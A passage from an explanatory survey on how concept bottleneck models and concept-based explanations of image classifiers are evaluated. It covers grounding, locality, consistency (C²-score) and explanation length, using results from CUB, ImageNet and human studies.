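$$\text{existence}_l = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[q_j \in \Lambda]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On CUB, the top concept was present in 49.3% of all test photographs and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For the top five concepts, the figures were 41.2% and 45.8%.

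This score may be too harsh, because the absence of a concept can also be evidence. If "white throat" has a negative value and a negative weight, their product is positive and supports a species with a black throat. In one example, the top concept for an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The model may have wrongly detected a white throat, or it may have correctly used the absence of one as evidence. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top one was present 84.3% of the time.

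The location score uses a heat map for each concept. CUB records the centre point of 12 body parts, and 89 of the 112 concepts relate to one of them. If $p_j$ is the centre of the relevant part and $\Omega_j$ the region where the heat map is strongest,

$$\text{location}_l = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[p_j \in \Omega_j]$$

Aysel and colleagues varied the size of the region. The last column below shows how often a region chosen at random would contain the point.

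| Share of the image in the region | Location score, top concept | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The heat maps barely beat random regions. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a fixed region there might do as well. But a post-hoc model learns its concepts from relatively few examples, and Aysel and colleagues expect a standard concept bottleneck model trained on labels for individual photographs to do better. They describe their scores as sanity checks, not measures of how useful an explanation is.

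### Changing the rest of the image

A more direct test of location is to change part of the image and check whether the concept's value changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Naveen Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept. If an encoder uses only this region, changes elsewhere in the image should not affect the concept's value.

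Their most severe test searches for the worst possible change outside the region. With $k$ concepts and an encoder $g$, the score for a photograph $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{x'} \left| g(x')_j - g(x)_j \right|$$

where $x'$ can be any image that matches $x$ inside concept $j$'s region. Raman and colleagues call this locality leakage, although it doesn't measure hidden information about the label. They tried it on drawings of up to eight shapes, each independently a triangle or a square, so no shape gave any clue to another. Every encoder identified the shapes perfectly. Even so, changes outside the region moved the concept values by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in encoders with seven layers.

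The search can produce images unlike anything a user would encounter, so a second test uses only real images. It replaces $x'$ with another image from the data set in which concept $j$ has the same true value. Training on more varied combinations of concepts lowered this score. When models were trained on half the available combinations, the score was 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. But two photographs of black-winged birds also differ in the wings themselves, so ordinary recognition errors raise the score too.

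The third test hides part of the image. Let $M(x, i)$ be the photograph with concept $i$'s region blacked out. The researchers compared two average changes:

$$\left| g(M(x,j))_j - g(x)_j \right| \quad \text{and} \quad \left| g(M(x,i))_j - g(x)_j \right|$$

Hiding the concept's own region should cause a large change (left), while hiding a region that doesn't overlap with it should cause a change close to zero (right).

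| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO | Ordinary, seven layers | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | Ordinary, seven layers | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On CUB, hiding the tail affected the prediction of a tail concept hardly more than hiding another part did. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after a black patch covered the tail. Raman and colleagues think the encoder infers tail colour from the colour of the body and head. They suggest that CUB's labels may encourage this, because they give a tail colour even for birds whose tails are out of view.

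Which model appears better grounded can depend on the test. On the shapes, the ordinary seven-layer encoder had the worst possible score in the adversarial search (1.000, against 0.724 for the concept embedding model) but responded to masks almost exactly as it should. Raman and colleagues recommend embedding models partly because of the search results, although the masking results favour the ordinary encoder.

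A theorem in the same paper explains how an encoder can be accurate without using the right region. Suppose $s$ clues from other concepts each predict the target concept with an error of at most $\alpha$, and each clue appears with probability at least $\beta$. Then a predictor that uses only those other concepts can achieve an error of

$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that no clue appears, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear 30% of the time and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is about 8%. An encoder could therefore predict tail colour correctly more than 90% of the time without using the tail.

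### SUB: replacing one attribute

SUB, short for "Substitutions on CUB", tests how a model responds when evidence is replaced, rather than just removed with a black patch. Its 38,400 generated pictures show familiar species with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A grounded model should raise its value for "yellow crown" and lower its value for "blue crown".

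Bader and colleagues made the pictures with FLUX, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to match a text prompt. FLUX tends to draw a normal blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. The researchers therefore generated two pictures side by side from the same noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown, and kept only the blue jay. At each step, their method compares the noise that FLUX would remove from the two pictures and averages it wherever the difference is small. The averaging covers the whole picture at first and has stopped by the end, so the pictures share an early layout that includes the yellow crown and then develop separately.

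They then filtered the results heavily:

1. They kept 33 species that FLUX draws well. A bird classifier had to identify all 20 trial pictures of a species.
2. They chose 45 attributes that a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could recognise reliably in CUB photographs.
3. They generated 500 pictures for each pairing of species and attribute, and the same vision-language model selected the best 50. They dropped any pairing with fewer than 50 acceptable pictures.
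4. People checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed attributes and pairings that had not come out well.

This left 768 pairings and 32 attributes. Bader and colleagues scored the concept bottleneck models on the 17 attributes that are among the usual 112 concepts. One score is the share of pictures in which the model detects the new attribute, and the other is the share in which it no longer predicts the old one. The last column below is their average. Bader and colleagues also varied the model's design and its training labels. The labels came from either the species or the individual photograph, and were either yes-or-no or graded by the annotators' confidence.

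| Model | Training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Species, yes or no | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Joint | Species, yes or no | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Separate network per concept | Species, yes or no | 0.4% | 100% | 50% |
| Concept embedding | Species, yes or no | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| Independent | Species, graded | 12.9% | 94.0% | 53% |
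| Independent | Photograph, yes or no | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
| Human volunteers | – | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

Every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which Bader and colleagues compare to a coin toss. The comparison is a little unfair because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a good detector should output "absent" more often than "present". The scores for detecting the new attribute and dropping the old one are more informative together. The model with a separate network for each concept almost never detected the new attribute and always dropped the old one, as would a model that output "absent" every time. The concept embedding model's average of 66% shows some real response to the change, though far less than the volunteers'.

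Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. In their opening example, a model gave the altered blue jay exactly the same concept list as a normal one. A model that inferred concepts only from the species, and still recognised the species, would score zero on both measures. The independent and joint models scored much higher, so they probably combine evidence about the species with some evidence about the attribute. Switching to labels for individual photographs raised the independent model's average only from 46% to 53%.

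A model trained on photographs may also score lower on generated pictures for reasons unrelated to grounding. The bird classifier's perfect results on unaltered FLUX pictures make this less likely, but that classifier is a different network from the concept models.

Bader and colleagues also tested six general vision-language models, including versions of CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each group of attributes, such as crown colours, the models had to pick one or none. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random choice. But all six picked the old, removed attribute in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times as often as chance. Training on a wide range of images reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

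### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Many newer concept models depend on vision-language models for their concept labels, because human labels are expensive. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what this does to the concepts. They compared an ordinary model trained on human labels with four that learned from vision-language models:

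- LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP's scores for how well each image matches each concept's description.
- VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which draws a box around each concept it detects, and discards doubtful detections.
- A simple baseline trains on yes-or-no answers from a small model called LLaVA-Phi3.

All five used the same concept lists on three data sets: computer-drawn 3D shapes, celebrity faces labelled male or female, and birds (CUB). The table gives results for faces and birds. Label F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

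| Model | Faces: label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage gap | Birds: label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

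Models often predicted well despite having poor concepts. On the birds, LF-CBM identified species nearly as well as the model with human labels, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for that model. An AUC below 0.5 would normally mean that a concept's values tend to be higher when the concept is absent than when it is present, which is implausible as an average over 112 concepts. The differences between models are therefore safer to interpret than the absolute values.

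The leakage gap compares predicted concepts with true ones. A program sorts the $k$ concepts from least to most correlated with the label. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using predicted values and one using true values, and subtracts their F1 scores:

$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

The final score averages the positive gaps over all list lengths and rescales the result so that its maximum is 1:

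$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

Concepts that have little to do with the label should be poor predictors of it, so a large gap early in the list suggests that these concepts carry extra information. But Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts labels badly will also have small gaps. On CUB, the rank correlation between label F1 and the leakage score was 0.97. LaBo's leakage score of 0.01 on that dataset may therefore be due more to its poor species predictions than to clean concepts.

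The quality of the automatic labels varied widely. On CUB, Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall against the reference labels, and VLG-CBM had by far the best concepts of the four. On the 3D shapes, LLaVA's labels had only 13% precision and 13% recall. These annotators are small or older (CLIP dates from 2021), so the results are weak evidence about current vision-language models. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better, at a higher cost. Closer agreement with the reference labels would still show only that concepts were correctly marked as present or absent, because none of the study's scores measures which part of the image produced a concept's value.

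### Why the right location is not enough

Even a heat map that highlights exactly the right pixels would not show that a concept means what its name suggests. An encoder for "black wings" might use only the wing pixels but respond to the wings' shape, which differs between black-winged and other species in the training set. This encoder would pass a location test and a masking test, but recolouring the wings would expose the error, because its prediction would not change.

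A unit can also pass a response test without representing the concept it is named for. For example, a unit that responds to yellow anywhere on the head would pass SUB's test for "yellow crown". To rule this out, researchers would need to check that the unit's value stays low in pictures of birds with a yellow throat and a crown of another colour. SUB scores only the new attribute and the one it replaced, so it doesn't show whether a model's other concepts stay unchanged. Tests of consistency measure whether a unit keeps one meaning across many images.

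People took part in some of this work, mainly by judging images. Workers labelled CUB, and volunteers checked SUB's images and provided its human baseline. Raman and colleagues, Aysel and colleagues, and Debole and colleagues all used programs to compute their scores. None of these tests showed people a model's concepts and asked what they understood, although Margeloiu and colleagues hoped that later work would show concepts to experts.

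*Show and Tell* (2025) showed 25 participants the five images that most activated a unit and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept and whether the unit's name described it. Units from the paper's concept model scored higher than units that a program had named in an ordinary network. But if all five images showed birds with black wings, participants would rate the name "black wings" highly even if the unit responded to the birds' bills.

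## Tests of consistency: whether a concept means the same thing across images

Suppose one unit in a concept layer has a high value for wheels in some photographs and for round faces in others, so no single name fits it. A grounding test on a photograph of a car might miss the problem, because the unit does respond to the wheel. Someone would find the problem only by comparing the images that activate the unit. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of one that responds to both cellphones and rulers.

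A mixed unit does not necessarily lower label accuracy. For example, a model could tell cars from cats using only this unit and a second one for fur. Its car score is the first unit's value minus the fur value, and its cat score is the fur value. A car has wheels and no fur, so it scores 1 for "car" and 0 for "cat". A cat has a round face and fur, so it scores 0 for "car" and 1 for "cat". The model labels both images correctly, even though its first unit responds to wheels in one and a round face in the other.

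If people had labelled every photograph for wheels, measuring concept accuracy would reveal that the wheel unit is also high for cats. Many newer models have no such labels and instead discover concepts from the data. Knab and colleagues note that this often produces hundreds or thousands of concepts, which makes inspection by hand difficult. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that even with labels, the internal features behind an accurate concept prediction can stay mixed.

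### A model that discovers its own concepts

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) proposed both a model with discovered concepts and a score for their consistency. The model inserts a sparse autoencoder into a trained image classifier. This small network rewrites the classifier's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a concept. The dictionaries for ImageNet have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, and usually no more than 16 or 32 are active at each position in an image.

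The rest of the classifier uses only the rewritten values, so FaCT's answer depends on its concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model. But nobody chooses or names the concepts, and the layers after them can be much more complex than a linear label predictor. The classifier uses B-cos layers, whose outputs split exactly into contributions from their inputs, so researchers can calculate how much each pixel contributed to a concept's value.

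### Computing the C²-score

Earlier consistency measures compared the region that activates a concept with object parts that people had outlined. This comparison fails when the outlines don't match the concepts. FaCT gives examples of one concept that responds to ships' masts, which the annotators had not outlined, and another that responds to the blaze on a dog's face, which is smaller than any outlined part. The concept-consistency score (C²-score) replaces the outlines with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels.

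The calculation for concept $k$ has four steps:

1. Find the region. In each image $I$, every pixel $p$ gets a weight $a_{k,I}(p)$, its share of the concept's value. The weights add up to 1.
2. Describe the region. The small version of DINOv2 and a second network that sharpens its output give each pixel a list of features, $h_I(p)$. The program subtracts the data set's average features and then takes a weighted average over the pixels:

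$$e_k(I) = \sum_p a_{k,I}(p)\, h_I(p)$$

3. Compare the images. The program takes the cosine similarity between the descriptions of every pair of images, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Images that activate the concept more strongly count for more, through weights $s_{k,I}$ that also add up to 1:

$$\text{Consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} s_{k,I}\, s_{k,J}\, \cos\big(e_k(I), e_k(J)\big)$$

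4. Subtract a baseline. The program averages the result over all $K$ concepts and subtracts the consistency of a fake concept that highlights a random region in every image:

$$C^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{Consistency}_k - \text{Consistency}_{\text{random}}$$

Suppose 100 photographs activate a unit equally. If all of them show wheels, and DINOv2 represents every wheel identically, the consistency is 0.99 rather than 1, because the sum leaves out each image's comparison with itself. If half show wheels and half show faces, and the similarity between DINOv2's representations of wheels and faces is zero, the consistency is 0.49. But a unit that responds only to wheels would also get about 0.49 if the similarity between different wheels averaged about 0.5, so the score can't distinguish one varied concept from two narrow ones.

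Parchami-Araghi and colleagues scored each concept on the 5% of its activating test images with the highest activations, using at least ten images where available. *DUNE* (2026) uses a similar score on each unit's top 100 images. Neither method would detect that a unit that responds strongly to wheels also responds weakly to faces, although the weak responses can still affect the model's answers.

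### Scores for FaCT and for ordinary units

The cleanest comparison is between FaCT's concepts and the original units of the same classifiers, because both have exact pixel contributions.

| Images | Network | Layer | Original units | FaCT's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Last of four blocks | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | Third of four blocks | 0.11 | 0.39 |
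| CUB | ResNet-34 | Third of four blocks | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| CUB | ResNet-34 | Last of four blocks | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's accuracy fell by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% in these two CUB tests, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model with less consistent units.

FaCT's concepts also scored higher than those from CRAFT, an earlier method that finds separate concepts for each class, but that comparison is harder to interpret. Random regions had a consistency of 0.0005 across all of ImageNet's test images but 0.40 within a single class, because images of the same class resemble one another. Subtracting this higher baseline keeps a class-specific concept from getting credit for that resemblance, but it also limits a perfect class-specific concept to a score of about 0.60, while a perfect shared concept would score nearly 1. CRAFT's regions also come from enlarged,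 low-resolution maps, so some of its lower score may reflect imprecise regions.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, have since used the C²-score for another model with discovered concepts, alongside measures based on outlined parts.

### Agreement with people's ratings

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate 200 FaCT concepts and 60 original units from DenseNet-121, half of each from an early layer and half from a late one. Each question showed the ten images that most activated a concept, with the contributing pixels highlighted, and the volunteers rated how interpretable and consistent the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the original units in both layers.

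A second version of each FaCT question left out the highlighting, and no volunteer saw both versions. Highlighting helped most with simple patterns, such as upward-facing curves, a concept whose rating rose by 2.5 points. The average rise in the early layer was about half a point, but the published analysis focuses on concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to get higher ones from the next group of raters even without highlighting, so chance may explain part of the rise.

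The researchers compared each volunteer's ratings of late-layer concepts with the concepts' consistency scores. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. This is good agreement for a score computed without users, although the question volunteers answered combined consistency with interpretability. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a study designed to test the score could reveal more.

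The correlations also don't cover the early layer, where many concepts are colours or simple shapes. People can see what a yellow bus and a yellow flower have in common, but a network that mainly represents objects may give them dissimilar representations. The correlations could therefore be weaker for such concepts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested a related score more directly. The score compares whole images instead of regions, so it may penalise a unit that responds to helmets in otherwise different scenes. Across 1,000 questions, 71 online workers chose which of two sets of images was more focused on a single thing. The majority chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, barely better than chance, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. This kind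 of score can separate clear concepts from muddled ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two concepts with similar scores people would find clearer.

### Comparing people's own descriptions

Another way to measure consistency is to ask several people what a concept is and check whether they agree. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 58 participants. ConEx uses concepts to explain a trained image classifier. It uses a language model to propose attributes for each class, finds these attributes in photographs, and then looks for matching patterns in the classifier's internal values. It is not a concept bottleneck model, because the classifier's prediction never passes through the concepts.

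The study compared ConEx with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD, on five ImageNet classes. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by typical images. They chose the candidate that matched the highlighted region. They also marked the candidates they recognised and described each in one or two words.

A program converted people's descriptions of the concepts to GloVe vectors, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and calculated two average cosine similarities. The first is between different people's descriptions of the same concept and should be high. The second is between descriptions of different concepts from the same class and should be low. Without the second measure, a method could score well with ten concepts that everyone calls "fur".

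| Method | Same concept | Different concepts | Recognised | Correct match | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 49.5% | 58.5% | 0.53 |
| MCD | 0.47 | 0.39 | 62.3% | 34.3% | 0.56 |
| ConEx | 0.52 | 0.28 | 70.5% | 72.1% | 0.68 |

The difference between the two similarities is more informative than either one alone. It is 0.24 for ConEx but only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD. For ACE and MCD, participants' descriptions of the same concept were hardly more alike than their descriptions of different ones. Word vectors are a rough measure of agreement. "Black" and "white" occur in similar contexts, so two people who disagree completely about a colour can appear to agree. Participants also described only the concepts they recognised, so the comparison leaves out the most confusing ones, including about half of ACE's.

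In the matching task, participants could choose up to three of the five candidates. If any correct choice counted, someone who guessed three at random would succeed 60% of the time. People can also rule out wrong answers without understanding the right one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with an older two-choice test, in which they replaced the images meant to explain a unit with nearly uninformative ones. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another.

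The last column gives one of ConEx's automatic scores, the average similarity between a concept's learned pattern and the classifier's internal values for new image regions that show the concept. The three methods rank in the same order on this score as on the similarity of people's descriptions. With only three methods, the orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the two measures agree. Elisha and colleagues did not report a correlation between automatic scores and descriptions for individual concepts. The order also differs on the matching task, in which ACE did better than MCD.

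### Dependence on another network

The C²-score measures consistency using DINOv2's features, so if DINOv2 gave wheels and round faces similar features because both are round, a unit that responded to both would score well. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues list this dependence on DINOv2 as an open question. Technical choices also affect the score. The network that sharpened DINOv2's output gave even unrelated objects somewhat similar features, so the calculation subtracts the average features.

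*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 between its automatic scores and people's judgements. It also found that agreement about which concepts are similar varied with the network used to compare them, so a different network could change the ranking of concepts.

Colin and colleagues give another reason for caution about DINOv2. People tended to feel sure about its features but describe them differently. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models and analysed responses from 377 participants. Some participants saw images that activated a feature, described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were. DINOv2's features had the highest average confidence (3.68)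 but the lowest agreement (0.433). A model of similar size trained on labelled images had slightly lower confidence (3.61) and the highest agreement (0.519).

This evidence is indirect because Colin and colleagues tested individual features from a larger version of DINOv2, whereas the C²-score compares regions using all the features of the small version together. Overall similarity could match people's judgements even if many individual features don't.

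### Consistent concepts with no name, the wrong name or no importance

The C²-score doesn't measure how easily a concept can be named. People can see what the curve concept has in common across images without having a good word for it, and FaCT's instructions warned volunteers that some clear concepts would be hard to name. Such a concept may still help someone compare two images, but it can't be a readable entry in a list like "black wings, black bill".

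Adding names afterwards can introduce errors that consistency scores don't detect, because the scores don't depend on the names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, an automatic naming tool, on six concepts behind their model's classification of a basketball photograph as volleyball. Even after they picked the best of the tool's top three suggestions for each concept, a concept they describe as "limbs" was named "flexible", and one for people in sports shirts was named "rugby".

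A concept can also be consistent without being useful to the person reading the explanation. On CUB, FaCT found many concepts for backgrounds such as branches and water. A unit that responds only to branches can have a high consistency score, even though a birdwatcher would not use branches to identify a species.

The published score is a plain average, so it also doesn't reflect how much the model relies on each concept. In FaCT's early layers, removing a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy. These concepts were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they store average values needed to reconstruct any picture. A concept that is always active is unlikely to stand for one visible thing, but a few such concepts hardly affect an average over 8,192. FaCT can calculate every concept's contribution to an answer, so researchers could weight the average by contribution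 to check whether the concepts that contribute most are consistent.

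## How many concepts an explanation can use

Even clean, grounded and consistent concepts are little use to someone who has too many to read. The usual CUB list has 112 concepts, and models that discover their own can have thousands. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave people much shorter lists and concluded that an explanation should use no more than 32 concepts.

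### Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk, who on average rated their knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5. The study used an ordinary network, rather than a concept bottleneck model, to classify photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. However, the network's explanations had the same form as a linear label predictor and gave each scene a score.

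Participants marked every concept on a list as present or absent in a photograph. As they did so, the interface updated the scores of four candidate scenes. They then picked the scene they thought the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give the model's prediction the highest score.

Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene. According to the preprint *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), the 32-concept group had 50 people and the others had 25 each. People in the 32-concept group judged five photographs instead of ten, because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

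| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People with longer lists took more time overall and missed more of the concepts in the photograph. They spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8, so haste may explain some of the misses.

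Prediction accuracy hardly changed with the length of the list. For the concept groups, however, the researchers calculated the predictions in the last column by finding which scene scored highest from the participants' marks, rather than asking participants to guess. The figures therefore don't measure whether anyone can combine 32 weights without help. A longer list may also contain more overlapping evidence, which would make each missed concept matter less. The concept groups' lead over the example images is at most 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points in groups of this size.

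The limit of 32 comes mainly from a second task, which measured preference. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, and chose the length they liked best. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%. Nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts, so the study didn't find a point at which performance collapses. The votes also depended on the match rates people saw. One participant chose 16 because longer explanations seemed to be only slightly more correct.

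Later work has treated these results as more conclusive than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses them to justify a proxy metric that rises when more explanations stay below a chosen length. It cites eight concepts as the length with the highest accuracy, but accuracy was only 1.2 points higher with eight concepts than with 32.

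Ramaswamy and colleagues also found problems with the concepts. Methods that explain an already trained network need a separate set of images with concept labels, called probe data, and the choice of images can change the explanation. The top concepts for "corn field" included "field" and "plant" with one set and "dog" with another. Many concepts were also harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. The researchers trained linear models on general image features from CUB and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or species was. The median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. A model that recognises species well but concepts badly may be identifying the species from something other than the concepts.

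### Why random concepts can give accurate answers

Long concept lists make this easier. Many newer models start from a trained image network, use a linear layer to turn its features into concept values, and then use a linear label predictor to turn those values into an answer. Suppose the network produces two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the best score for "raven" is $3z_1 + z_2$. If the linear layer computes two arbitrary "concepts", $a = z_1 + z_2$ and $b = z_1 - z_2$, the label predictor can recover the original score exactly as $2a + b$, whether $a$ and $b$ are named "black wings" and "black bill" or two random words.

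Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Let $d$ be the number of features and $k$ the number of concepts, each a random mixture of the features. Let $E(k)$ be the average squared error when a linear predictor uses those concepts to copy a classifier with weights $w$. Then

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

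where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit on the error falls steadily as concepts are added, and once there are as many concepts as features, the copy is perfect. High accuracy with a long list is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

Srivastava and colleagues responded by counting how many concepts the label predictor uses. If $W$ is its table of weights, with $C$ classes and $k$ concepts, the number of effective concepts (NEC) is

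$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[W_{ij} \ne 0]$$

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class. In the raven example, crow and raven each have three non-zero weights, so the NEC is 3. To reach a chosen NEC, the researchers train the label predictor with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, then remove the smallest remaining weights. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which they consider low enough for a user to inspect every concept, though they did not test that number with users.

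The table below gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random model's concept layer was untrained, while those of LF-CBM and VLG-CBM learned from vision-language models.

| Images | Image network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB | Trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

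Limiting the NEC usually exposes the random concepts, but not in the last row. There, random concepts reached 69% accuracy at an NEC of 5, beating LF-CBM by 15 points and coming within seven points of VLG-CBM. The image network had already learned to tell the species apart, so even random mixtures of its features probably contained a lot of information about them. A respectable accuracy at an NEC of 5 therefore doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful.

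### One concept can be enough to leak

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found a more serious problem with VLG-CBM. When they replaced its concepts for CUB with random words, the model still came close to an ordinary network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision.

The cause was the way VLG-CBM labels its training images. It first assigns concepts to species, then looks for each concept only in pictures of its assigned species. A concept marked "present" only in pictures of ravens is almost the same as the label "raven", whatever the concept is called. When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every picture instead, accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words.

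They also criticised the NEC for restricting a model's vocabulary. A model with three classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts altogether, even if objects of the same class look very different. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts separately for each image and class. Let $u_{(1)}, u_{(2)}, \dots$ be the absolute contributions, weight times value, from largest to smallest. The count is the smallest $\kappa$ for which

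$$\sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{s=1}^{k} u_{(s)}$$

and the NCC is its average. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. In the raven example, black wings and black bill supply 3.6 of the raven score's 4.2 points, or 86%, so the count is three.

The NCC describes the length of an explanation better than the NEC, but neither count detects concepts with false names. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on random words do far better than chance even with a low NCC.

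### The linearity problem

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the failure of purely linear models a name, the linearity problem. If $h(x)$ stands for the image network's features, $W_c$ for the weights that produce the concepts and $W_f$ for the label predictor's weights, the answer is

$$W_f W_c\, h(x) = W h(x)$$

The two layers collapse into one, and training can set $W$ almost regardless of the concepts. Tapli and colleagues showed this on 100 classes from ImageNet. They gave linear models either random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", or words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Accuracy was above 85% with both lists.

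The collapse is complete only if the list has at least as many concepts as the network has features. With fewer, the product $W_f W_c$ can't represent every possible $W$, so the bottleneck still restricts the model. The random list had 2,500 strings, more than the image network's 2,048 features.

As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues gave the encoder a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero partway through the calculation. The model was then roughly 25 points less accurate with random strings than with relevant concepts. Accuracy therefore depended more on the choice of concepts, but the model with random strings still did far better than the 1% expected from guessing. Non-linearity doesn't prevent leakage, since the original deep encoders also leaked. Tapli and colleagues say their final models need further checks for leakage.

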